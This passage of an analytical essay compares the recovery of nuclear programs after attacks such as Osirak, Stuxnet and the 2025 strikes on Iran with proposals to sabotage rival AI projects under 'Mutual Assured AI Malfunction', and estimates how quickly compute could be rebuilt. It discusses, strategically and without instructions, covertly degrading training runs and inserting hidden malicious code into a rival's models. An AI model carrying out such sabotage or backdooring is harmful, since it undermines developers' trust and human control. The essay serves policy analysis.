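Iraq never got its reactor back, but it built a much larger program in secret. The BESA Center is therefore misleading when it says Iraq's program, like Syria's, never successfully restarted. It expects Iran's to follow the same path.

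### Natanz, 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the main and backup power to the site's enrichment plant. Kim Zetter described the damage a few days later in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. American and Israeli sources told reporters that Mossad was responsible. Iran said only IR-1 centrifuges were damaged. Natanz had about 6,000 of these and 1,000 of a newer model, the IR-2m.

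News reports put the delay at nine months. Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA inspections, told Zetter that Iran could replace the electrical equipment within weeks but would need much longer to clean metal dust out of the cascades' narrow pipes. He thought Iran would do better to abandon the damaged cascades and install 1,500 IR-2m centrifuges in an empty part of the hall. Each was about four times as powerful as an IR-1, so together they would match the 6,000 old IR-1s. He expected this to take about six months if Iran had the parts. On this forecast, Iran would lose half a year of production but end up with a more modern plant.

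Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent in response. It had never before enriched it to more than 20 percent. Iran carried out the plan, and inspectors have been unable to check the resulting stockpile since June 2025.

The sabotage almost certainly affected when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, but it is harder to say whether Iran would have done so anyway. Iran had been expanding its program since the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and it also had reason to seek leverage because talks to revive the agreement had just begun in Vienna. Still, Iran presented the 60 percent enrichment as its response to the sabotage, and uranium enriched to that level is now the material that matters most for an Iranian bomb.

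### What sixteen attacks can show

Fuhrmann and another political scientist, Sarah Kreps, began collecting cases after the raid on Syria. Their 2009 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use a nuclear weapon or become more aggressive in other ways.

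*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) identifies 16 cases from 1942 to 2007 in which state-sanctioned force was used against weapons-related facilities to delay a bomb. The peacetime attacks delayed programs modestly. The wartime attacks delayed them less, because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. Collins (2025) is more pessimistic in *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will*, where he says his research shows that such strikes "tend not to work".

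There is very little evidence for the peacetime finding. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, say that only two of the attacks happened in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. If peacetime raids worked only half the time, two raids would both succeed one time in four. Reiter also disputes that the Osirak raid caused a substantial delay. If he is right, only one of the two raids succeeded. Both raids also hit foreign-supplied reactors that had not started up, so the comparison can't show whether the delay came from attacking in peacetime or from the type of target.

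Several of the 14 wartime cases were repeated attacks on the same site, so they are not independent either. In Fuhrmann's survey, the attacks on states without nuclear weapons hit the programs of four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

Comparing countries that were attacked with countries that were spared is a crude way to judge whether attacks work, because attackers chose their targets partly by how easy and safe they were to hit. None of those four countries is known to have built a bomb. Fuhrmann also lists six states whose facilities an enemy seriously considered attacking but left alone, and all six have had nuclear weapons: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Germany and Iraq also lost wars, which would have ended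 their programs even without attacks on nuclear plants.

Kreps and Fuhrmann see a paradox in their results, because attacks have delayed programs when the attacker struck well before the threat was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. An attacker that strikes early also can't be sure that the other state would ever have built a bomb.

The June 2025 strikes do not fit this scheme well. They started a war instead of taking place during one, and the bombs hit the known enrichment plants accurately. Most of the 60 percent enriched uranium still survived, partly because it was too deep to reach. Better weapons may have solved one of the problems that limited earlier wartime attacks, but hidden or deeply buried material can still survive.

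### Do attacks speed up advanced programs?

Braut-Hegghammer proposed a more specific rule in her 2011 brief for the Belfer Center. She suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how far the program has come:

- A state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up, because starting again looks too expensive and suppliers may refuse to help.
- A state that is moving toward a complete fuel cycle may go either way. Rebuilding costs more, but the attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a deterrent.
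- A state that has mastered the fuel cycle may speed up. It can rebuild faster, and it has officials and institutions with a stake in doing so.

She called this a plausible hypothesis and cautioned that a state's security environment also matters. She counted only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure (Vemork, Osirak and al-Kibar), leaving out broader wars and sabotage. The table applies her hypothesis to those three attacks and to the other cases.

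| Attack | State of the program | What the rule predicts | What followed | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1942 to 1944 | Research, no working reactor | Discouragement | Germany kept trying to get heavy water | Poor, but it was fighting a world war |
| Osirak, 1981 | Research reactors, no enrichment | Discouragement | A larger secret program | Poor |
| Iraq, 1991 | Building enrichment plants | Mixed | The program ended under inspections and sanctions | Impossible to tell |
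| Al-Kibar, 2007 | One nearly finished reactor | Discouragement | Syria did not rebuild | Good |
| Stuxnet, around 2009 and 2010 | Low-level enrichment on a large scale | Acceleration | Repairs, but slower expansion | Poor |
| Natanz, 2020 and 2021 | Enrichment up to 20 percent by 2021 | Acceleration | Enrichment to 60 percent | Good |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment up to 60 percent | Acceleration | No visible repairs, but signs of a stronger motive | Undecided |

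Osirak is the hardest case to fit to the rule, although it is the one Braut-Hegghammer knows best. By her own account, Iraq's program was drifting before the attack and the reactor was mainly for learning. Iraq therefore seems to have had little infrastructure, yet the attack led to a more determined effort. We could put Iraq in the middle group, where mixed results are expected, but then Syria arguably belongs there too.

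Other writers also have trouble classifying Iraq's program. 19FortyFive lists Osirak among attacks on "advanced or dispersed efforts", which it says were less successful. But Fuhrmann and Kreps say Israel could destroy the reactor because Iraq had concentrated its facilities in one place. If analysts decide how advanced a program was after seeing how it responded to an attack, the rule that attacks on advanced programs are less successful will always appear to hold.

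Stuxnet is a weak test of the pattern because a government must know of an attack to react to it, and Iran may not have known for months why its centrifuges were breaking. The 2021 blackout was an obvious attack, and Iran responded openly within two days by accelerating enrichment, but that is not the same as deciding to build a weapon.

### The expectation for Iran

Braut-Hegghammer named Iran as a state that could make fissile material but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb. She wrote that an attack might strengthen their desire for a bomb and bring it closer. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to recover well because it had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and did not depend on foreign suppliers as Iraq and Syria had. They also thought it had the people to rebuild "in relatively short order".

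Iran has not visibly repaired its bombed enrichment plants, so the forecasts of a quick recovery look wrong so far. When Israel attacked, Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued that the attack might have pulled Iran back from the nuclear threshold "only slightly and likely temporarily". The damage to enrichment has lasted longer than that suggests, though Iran's remaining uranium may still keep it close to a bomb.

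More evidence supports the claim that attacks strengthen a government's desire for a bomb. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said on Iranian television in October 2025 that he would support building one if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister. About a year after the first strikes, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that Western officials considered the risk of a covert Iranian weapons effort greater than before the strikes. In July 2026 Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* reported an American assessment that Iran's new supreme leader wanted a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026) attributes news of these assessments to The New York Times.

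None of this is strong evidence of what the June 2025 strikes did. Shamkhani was expressing regret about the past, and news reports described the intelligence without giving the evidence behind it. Mojtaba Khamenei became leader only after the attacks of 28 February 2026 killed his predecessor, Ali Khamenei. His views may reflect the second war, or he may have held them since before the June 2025 strikes.

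Accounts also differ on whether Iran was working on weaponization before June 2025. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that between late 2023 and early 2025 Iran did not rush to build a bomb but quietly advanced its weaponization work. Just Security says American intelligence had consistently found that Iran was not doing such work. If Iran was already moving toward a weapon, some of what looks like a response to the strikes began before them.

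Iran has not openly abandoned its treaty commitments either. In October 2024 it threatened to leave the NPT and pursue a weapon if Israel attacked, and after the strikes 19FortyFive judged that the threat was probably serious. But in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA of its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, according to Newsday. Iran gives up little by saying this while it keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites, but it had threatened to leave the treaty altogether.

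Braut-Hegghammer could still be right, because eighteen months is a short time. Iraq needed more than four years after the Osirak raid to separate any uranium. The attacks could also bring an Iranian bomb closer by leading Iran to build one when it otherwise never would have, even if the work now takes, say, a year instead of six months.

### What governs recovery

These cases suggest that recovery depends more on whether the state can do without what it lost than on how much the attack destroyed. Syria's program stopped after it lost one building, while Natanz kept producing enriched uranium after losing about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet. In June 2025 Iran lost most of its enrichment industry but probably kept the enriched uranium that most of that industry's work had gone into making.

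Supporters of the American strikes on Iran hoped the threat of more would deter it from rebuilding, according to Friedman, a contributor to Blue Blaze's *Special Roundtable on Iran*. Friedman calls this a risky gamble because critics think the strikes may only make Iran more determined. The threat was credible partly because Israel had already attacked Iran's air defenses. According to the Washington Institute, Israeli strikes in April and October 2024 took out the radars of six S-300 missile batteries, one of which protected Isfahan and Natanz.

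So far the threat seems to have discouraged visible repairs and encouraged secrecy. On the first day of the second war, Gerami (2026) predicted in *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* that if the Iranian government survived, it might conceal more of its nuclear program and rebuild gradually. The concealment is well documented, but the rebuilding of enrichment is not. Ynet reported in July that Iran had moved ground forces to protect a fortified nuclear site because it feared an Israeli commando raid.

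The table compares the main factors in the three principal cases. "Weak" marks entries that depend on inference, interested witnesses or unverified reports.

| Factor | Iraq after 1981 | Natanz after Stuxnet | Iran after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving material | About 12.5 kg of French highly enriched uranium, half the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb | The low-enriched uranium stockpile, which kept growing | Probably most of the 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium (weak: no inspection since the strikes) |
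| Spare parts and factories | Could not build a replacement reactor | Made its own IR-1s and had thousands in reserve | Known workshops destroyed or damaged; some centrifuges may survive (weak) |
| Foreign suppliers | No replacement reactor from France; German help with centrifuges from 1988 | Little needed, apart from scarce special steel | Needs imports to replace workshops and the conversion plant; sanctions make them harder to get (weak on how much Iran can still buy) |
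| Expertise | Scientists available, but enrichment was new to them | Intact, with long practice at replacing broken machines | At least 14 scientists killed; effect on the work unknown (weak) |
| Motive | Probably stronger after the raid (weak: relies heavily on participants, and the war with Iran also mattered) | No clear change (weak) | Probably stronger (weak: unpublished intelligence, and a second war and a new leader also matter) |
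| Concealment | Extensive; the 1991 bombing missed the main centrifuge site | Little; Iran made repairs at a declared plant with IAEA cameras | No access to bombed sites, and one declared plant not located; hidden enrichment possible (weak) |
| Threat of repeated attack | Iraq dispersed and disguised its plants but kept working | The malware could strike again until Iran removed it, which may have kept some cascades idle (weak) | Attacked again in 2026 and still under threat; probably discourages visible repairs (weak: inferred from Iran's behavior) |

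## How have these cases been used in the argument over sabotaging AI programs?

Writers on AI mostly use the nuclear cases as brief illustrations. Supporters of sabotage cite Stuxnet as an example of secret sabotage, and the strikes on Iran as an example of acting before a rival has a dangerous technology. One critic cites Stuxnet as evidence that sabotage achieves little. Writers on both sides rarely discuss how the programs recovered, and the record supports their arguments less than they suggest.

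### The proposal

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all, so other states would have a reason to wreck the project first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and wanted governments to make it more stable.

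"Superintelligence Strategy" described a series of increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI program. The state could begin with espionage and then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, which the paper compared to Stuxnet. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help.

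The idea of bombing data centers dates back to at least 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI in an article in *Time*. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by MIRI's David Abecassis, begins with that article. When people debated the article online, Osirak came up as a precedent, and one reply was that no treaty had authorized the Israeli raid.

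That reply is effective against Yudkowsky, who wanted strikes to enforce an agreement. It is less effective against MAIM, because a state could sabotage a rival without any treaty, as Israel did at Osirak in 1981. Osirak is therefore a closer precedent for MAIM than for Yudkowsky's plan, but the main essays on MAIM hardly discuss it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), three months after the first strikes on Iran. Many had compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could retaliate after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM depends on preemption instead of retaliation, and called it "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They used Iran only to explain how MAIM would work, and did not claim that the strikes had succeeded.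 But the comparison helps their case only if preemption can hold a program back.

### Could sabotage stop the work?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that an attack on an AI project is much less certain to succeed than a nuclear strike. The victim can rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere. It might also spread training across many sites or put computers underground. A state that doubts its attack will work has less reason to risk starting a war, and its rival has less reason to take the threat seriously.

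Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is currently easy to disrupt. Its data centers cost billions of dollars, and their size and heat make them hard to bury. Security at most AI companies is lax. Protecting a project would take time and money that its developers could otherwise spend getting ahead.

This is a good argument that a first attack could do damage, but Wildeford and Delaney's objection is about what happens afterward. Natanz was vulnerable to Stuxnet too, and Iran still replaced the broken centrifuges within months. The better reply is that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block them for months or years. Iraq could not get another reactor to replace Osirak, and a state that depends on foreign chips might have a similar problem.

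Abecassis cites Stuxnet as evidence against MAIM, writing that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. That matches about 1,000 broken machines out of roughly 9,000, but the 9,000 includes many centrifuges that were not yet spinning, and Olli Heinonen's guess about the damage would roughly double the share. The attackers also seem to have held back on purpose, so the figure is poor evidence of how much damage malware can do.

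Stuxnet is no better evidence that sabotage can disable a program for long, since monthly output at Natanz never fell below its earlier level and even Langner put the delay at only two years. Stuxnet is a reasonable model for MAIM's early steps if they are meant to slow a rival down, but not if they have to stop it.

Secretly damaging an AI training run may also be harder than breaking centrifuges. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a copy saved before the attack. Stuxnet could hide its effects by freezing the speed readings, but a model's scores change throughout training, so an attacker would have to invent believable new ones.

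An attacker might do better to undermine the developers' trust in the finished model. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its own models for military purposes. Similarly, in Langner's account, one aim of Stuxnet was to make Iran's engineers doubt their competence. But nobody has shown how much of Iran's delay came from such doubts.

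In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) agree that the effects of past cyberattacks, including Stuxnet, were often temporary. They argue that AI could change this by letting attackers find weaknesses and strike again faster than the victim can recover, and they propose comparing the speeds of attack and recovery.

Stuxnet briefly came close to breaking centrifuges as fast as Iran could install them. Iran removed roughly 170 to 400 a month, depending on when the breakage began, and had been installing about 260 a month. But Iran also had a large reserve. To keep the plant from recovering, the attackers would have needed to keep up that pace for years without being found.

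AI might make such a campaign possible, but it would also help defenders find and repair flaws. Bahrami and colleagues focus on attackers, and two of the five work for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for offensive cyber operations. But they also cite a rule that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. Stuxnet fits this rule fairly well, since the later version spread more aggressively and was easier to find.

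### Would the threat make a state stop?

MAIM is meant to work mainly by threat, so it could succeed without an attack if states stopped short of the red line. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that they would. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its project is essentially no better off than one whose project a rival destroys, because both lose the program. A threatened state may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

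Abecassis makes a related argument that the prospect of a delay would not discourage a determined government if superintelligence could bring world dominance or protect a state from a rival's dominance. To deter such a government, the attacker would have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which would make a wider war more likely.

A simple model shows where the two arguments differ. Let *V* be the value of winning the race and *p* the chance that the project succeeds despite sabotage. Let *C* be the harm a successful attack does beyond ending the project, and *B* the value of what a state keeps by stopping at the red line. Racing is worthwhile if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *B*, or equivalently if *p* > (*B* + *C*)/(*V* + *C*).

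| Invented case | *V* | *B* | *C* | Racing pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping saves nothing, and an attack costs only the project | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 percent |
| Stopping saves something, and an attack does wider harm | 100 | 10 | 5 | 14 percent |
| The same, but with a much larger prize | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 percent |

The RAND argument corresponds to the first row, where any chance of success is enough, while Abecassis is worried about the third. The model assumes that governments weigh only average gains and losses. Abecassis grants that a cautious government might stop anyway if it thought failure was very likely.

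Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply to RAND is that a rival could stop without giving up its whole program. They want to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that the rival could keep developing AI in other ways. In the model, this raises *B*. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also limit its own in return for an American slowdown. The United States would then lose less by stopping, since it would have less reason to fear falling behind.

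This reply works only if a state believes that stopping will keep it safe, and Iran's experience gives some reason for doubt. The United States left the 2015 agreement and later bombed inspected plants, although its own intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a bomb. Iran had by then gone far past the agreement's limits, but a government studying this case might still conclude that stopping just short of building a bomb does not prevent an attack.

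Iran also illustrates the critics' worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Iran raised its enrichment from low levels to 60 percent in stages, over more than a decade. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter, because nobody knows exactly where it is, and that later talks could make it clearer. Vagueness may have made Iran cautious about building a weapon, but Iran still accumulated most of what it needed for one.

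Delaney puts rough probabilities on the whole argument:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60 percent chance that, in that case, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so by Delaney's definitions the chance of such a delay is at least 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down. The estimates are personal judgments, and Delaney does not check them against Osirak, Stuxnet or Iran, though these cases bear directly on how much delay sabotage causes.

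### Buying time and sending a message

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Each act of sabotage would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. The sabotaged state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. If it pressed on, other states would know it was determined and could decide what to do next. MAIM would only have to work for some years, until governments had a more stable arrangement they could verify.

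The nuclear cases support part of this argument. Attacks can buy time, but whether the time is useful depends on what governments do with it. Stuxnet slowed the growth of Natanz, but Iran and world powers did not reach an interim deal until 2013. If the raid on Osirak delayed Iraq, the delay mattered because Saddam later invaded Kuwait. The United States and Iran had eight months after June 2025 to reach a settlement before the second war, but they failed. Advocates of sabotaging AI programs to buy time therefore need to explain how governments would reach an agreement during the delay, especially after one had attacked the other.

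Secret sabotage is harder to use to send a message. An attack cannot show resolve if the victim doesn't notice it, and Iran may not have noticed Stuxnet for months. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. This is plausible once a state suspects sabotage, but by then the attacker has lost some of the secrecy that made Stuxnet effective.

Iran responded to the April 2021 explosion at Natanz by enriching uranium to 60 percent. It may have had other reasons too, but an attack midway up the escalation ladder was followed by a step toward a bomb. This sequence is the most direct evidence in the nuclear record against Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that a rival will become more cautious as pressure rises.

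MAIM's proponents also hope that the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a precise threat, and under MAIM it would get that information only after the threat had worked. In Iran, attacks had the opposite effect, and inspectors lost access to the bombed sites.

Iraq accepted far-reaching inspections in 1991, but only under an embargo and after losing a war. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting inspections under such conditions.

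### Iran as a model of preemption

By early December 2026, Iran had not visibly repaired its bombed enrichment plants, and in that respect the strikes looked more successful than many analysts had expected. This would be encouraging for MAIM if it only had to keep a rival from openly running a large, known facility. A frontier data center is also large and easy to see.

The 2025 strikes have not shown that repeated attacks can keep Iran from building a bomb, because most of its 60 percent enriched uranium probably survived and nobody can rule out a small hidden plant. Iran may also be waiting for the threat to pass. In that case, the attackers would have to maintain the threat indefinitely or reach an agreement if they want to keep their gains.

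A larger problem with applying this example to the United States and China is that Israel and the United States attacked a country with no nuclear weapons and weak air defenses. In a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also have to decide whether to start a war based on uncertain intelligence about the other's progress, which Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

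The closest historical parallel may be the US decision not to bomb China's early nuclear program. The United States held back partly for fear of the military consequences, which would be far worse now. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear in flight, so even a conventional strike on an American data center could look like the start of a nuclear war.

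Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an unchecked race to superintelligence would also create a risk of war, with or without MAIM. They are right that critics sometimes blame the proposal for dangers that come from the race itself. But this doesn't make an attack between nuclear powers more practical, and the Iranian example doesn't show that such an attack would be practical.

Some American analysts have nevertheless begun to discuss such attacks. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security wrote that in some circumstances the US government should consider strikes on the data centers behind a Chinese artificial general intelligence (AGI) system, even before the system was finished. AGI is AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes also wanted the government to weigh the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military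 Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless.

During the second Iran war, Iran retaliated against the Gulf states by striking AI infrastructure, among other targets, and threatened the offices and staff of American AI companies, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026). In March Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These attacks show that a state at war may treat data centers as targets, but not whether bombing can stop an AI program, because Iran was retaliating against the United States and its partners rather than trying to keep a particular system from completing its training.

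RAND's alternative is to make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to preempt each other, and that the United States disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

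Iran's experience suggests that hardening can protect a program, since the uranium in the deep tunnels at Isfahan probably survived the 2025 strikes. But hardening can also alarm a rival, as Iran's digging at Pickaxe Mountain did. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay raised the same problem for AI, suggesting that a state could threaten any rival that tried to build a large underground data center. Hardening could calm rivals only if Mazarr's promise of restraint were believable.

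### Could an attack enlarge the effort?

Iraq's response to the 1981 attack suggests that sabotage could make the victim try harder, a possibility mostly missing from this debate. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that continues after sabotage, but they assume that protecting its project will leave it less to spend on research. Iraq paid for concealment and duplicate plants after 1981 and still spent far more on enrichment than before, because the government increased the total budget. Abecassis expects sabotage to slow both sides without stopping them, as he has often seen in tabletop exercises. Mazarr comes closer to describing what happened in Iraq when he warns that threats of disruption may encourage secrecy and arms racing.

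The omission matters because extra effort can cancel a delay. A government might speed up its AI program by taking over private companies' computing power and giving it to its leading lab. At least one model of strikes on AI accounts for this response, and it suggests that a weak attack could leave the leading lab with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

Iraq's case is suggestive mainly because its government quickly reorganized a drifting program after the Osirak raid. In the United States, private companies still make many of the main decisions about AI, and an attack could similarly persuade the government to take charge. Iraq then needed years to learn enrichment, whereas an AI developer could use methods it already knew on borrowed chips.

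The Iraqi evidence doesn't justify a confident prediction. The war with Iran might have led Saddam to start the same program anyway, and Iraq never finished a bomb. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence might also already be working as fast as it could, leaving it little room to speed up after an attack. The risk of enlarging the effort is therefore greatest if the attack comes early, while the government is only mildly interested. But Kreps and Fuhrmann found that early attacks were also the ones that delayed nuclear programs. Abecassis wants red lines well before the final stage, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That would give an attacker more time to act, but it could also give a state with no plan to race a reason to start.

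## Would a state replace destroyed computing power faster than Iraq or Iran replaced nuclear equipment?

A state would probably replace destroyed AI chips faster than Iraq or Iran replaced a reactor or an enrichment plant, as long as the factories that make the chips kept supplying it. There are few such factories, and they take years to build and often belong to another country. A state that lost access to them could be unable to replace its chips, just as Iraq never replaced the Osirak reactor.

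No major AI power has lost much of its compute to an attack, so nobody has measured how long recovery takes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists as an open question how long a state would need to make its own AI chips or build a data center. The evidence is mostly construction times and one detailed model. There are also two partial precedents from 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and Chinese AI companies began to lose access to American chips overseas.

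### Centrifuges and chips

A data center, like an enrichment plant, holds thousands of small, similar machines. If an attack destroys half of them, the owner can keep running the rest, as Iran did at Natanz after Stuxnet.

The supply of AI chips grows much faster than Iran's supply of centrifuges did. In 2009 Iran was installing about 260 centrifuges a month, or 3 percent of its total. *AI chips*, a collection of data and analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grows at the same rate, it rises by about 8 percent a month, and the next nine months of sales would match everything installed today. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly 6-fold, and Epoch AI sees weak signs that it is slowing further.

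The new chips are also better than the ones they replace. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power it shipped doubled. Iran could likewise replace old centrifuges with fewer, newer ones.

A government could also take AI chips from companies that use them for civilian work, such as running chatbots or recommending videos, and give them to its leading AI lab, which might then recover without new chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so the US government would have to deal with only a few owners. The nearest nuclear parallel is Iraq's 1990 plan to make a bomb from its reactor fuel, but that fuel held only enough uranium for about one bomb, whereas the civilian share of AI compute is very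 large.

China has much less compute to reassign than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States.

### Workshops and chip factories

Iran needed only months to replace its centrifuge workshop at Karaj in 2021, but a chip factory would take much longer. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years, including permits, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Even a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years. Most of the equipment comes from one company, ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it. The chipmaker then has to install it and learn to make chips with few defects.

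Destroying a leading chip factory would therefore be more like destroying Osirak than destroying a centrifuge workshop. Such a factory is large and easy to find, and few companies could supply another. Many of the most important factories are in Taiwan and belong to TSMC, which mainly supplies American customers. China could hurt American AI by blockading Taiwan, without firing at the United States. But a blockade would also reduce the supply of American-designed chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle.

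An attack on chip factories would not affect the chips already in data centers. It would limit the growth of a state's computing power more than its current work, so the effect would depend on how much more computing power the state needed. Similarly, bombing Iran's workshops left intact any centrifuges Iran had already stored.

A state that cannot buy chips legally may still be able to smuggle them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite American restrictions. That is more power than many of the largest AI data centers use. A smuggled chip is ready to use when it arrives, whereas Iraq spent about two years building a single working centrifuge with foreign help. Smuggling would help little, however, if the factories had stopped making chips.

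### Stored work and hidden sites

A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, preserve past work much as enriched uranium does, but a developer can easily copy them to other sites. An attack on data centers would therefore probably not destroy any finished models, although the owner would still need chips to run them. The researchers would also keep their expertise unless the attacker killed them, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

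A large AI project is harder to hide than a small enrichment plant. The roughly 100 advanced centrifuges Iran might need for a bomb would fit in a tunnel, whereas a leading AI developer uses hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

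But AI compute is much more spread out than Iran's enrichment program, which had three operating plants in June 2025. Destroying all 86 sites would still leave more than half of the world's AI compute.

Spreading the chips out further would be difficult, because many older data centers cannot run them. A rack of AI servers may draw 30 to 100 kilowatts, and sometimes as much as 250, and racks above about 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling (*AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle, 2026). An owner who wanted to move AI chips into ordinary server rooms might have to rebuild the power and cooling systems first.

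Putting data centers underground would probably take longer. Iran has made slow progress at its underground site at Pickaxe Mountain, and a large data center would also have to get rid of far more heat than a centrifuge hall. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is considering underground data centers after the Iranian attacks.

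Hiding could become a bigger advantage if AI needed fewer chips. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects are visible and open to sabotage partly because training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change. If better algorithms let a lab do the same work with a small fraction of the hardware, a hidden data center would be more like the small secret enrichment plant that worries analysts of Iran.

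### How long does rebuilding take?

Epoch AI published the estimates in the middle column in 2025. Several of these tasks can overlap, since an owner can order chips while builders are still working on the data center.

| What the state must obtain | Estimated time | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand rented chips | Almost none | None |
| Tens of thousands of new chips | About 6 months | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz after Stuxnet: 2 to 6 months |
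| A large data center | 1 to 2 years | Natanz after June 2025: no visible repair of the plants in almost 18 months |
| A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Pickaxe Mountain: apparently not operating after 6 years |
| New equipment for a chip factory | About 2 years | Karaj workshop after 2021: production moved within about 7 months |
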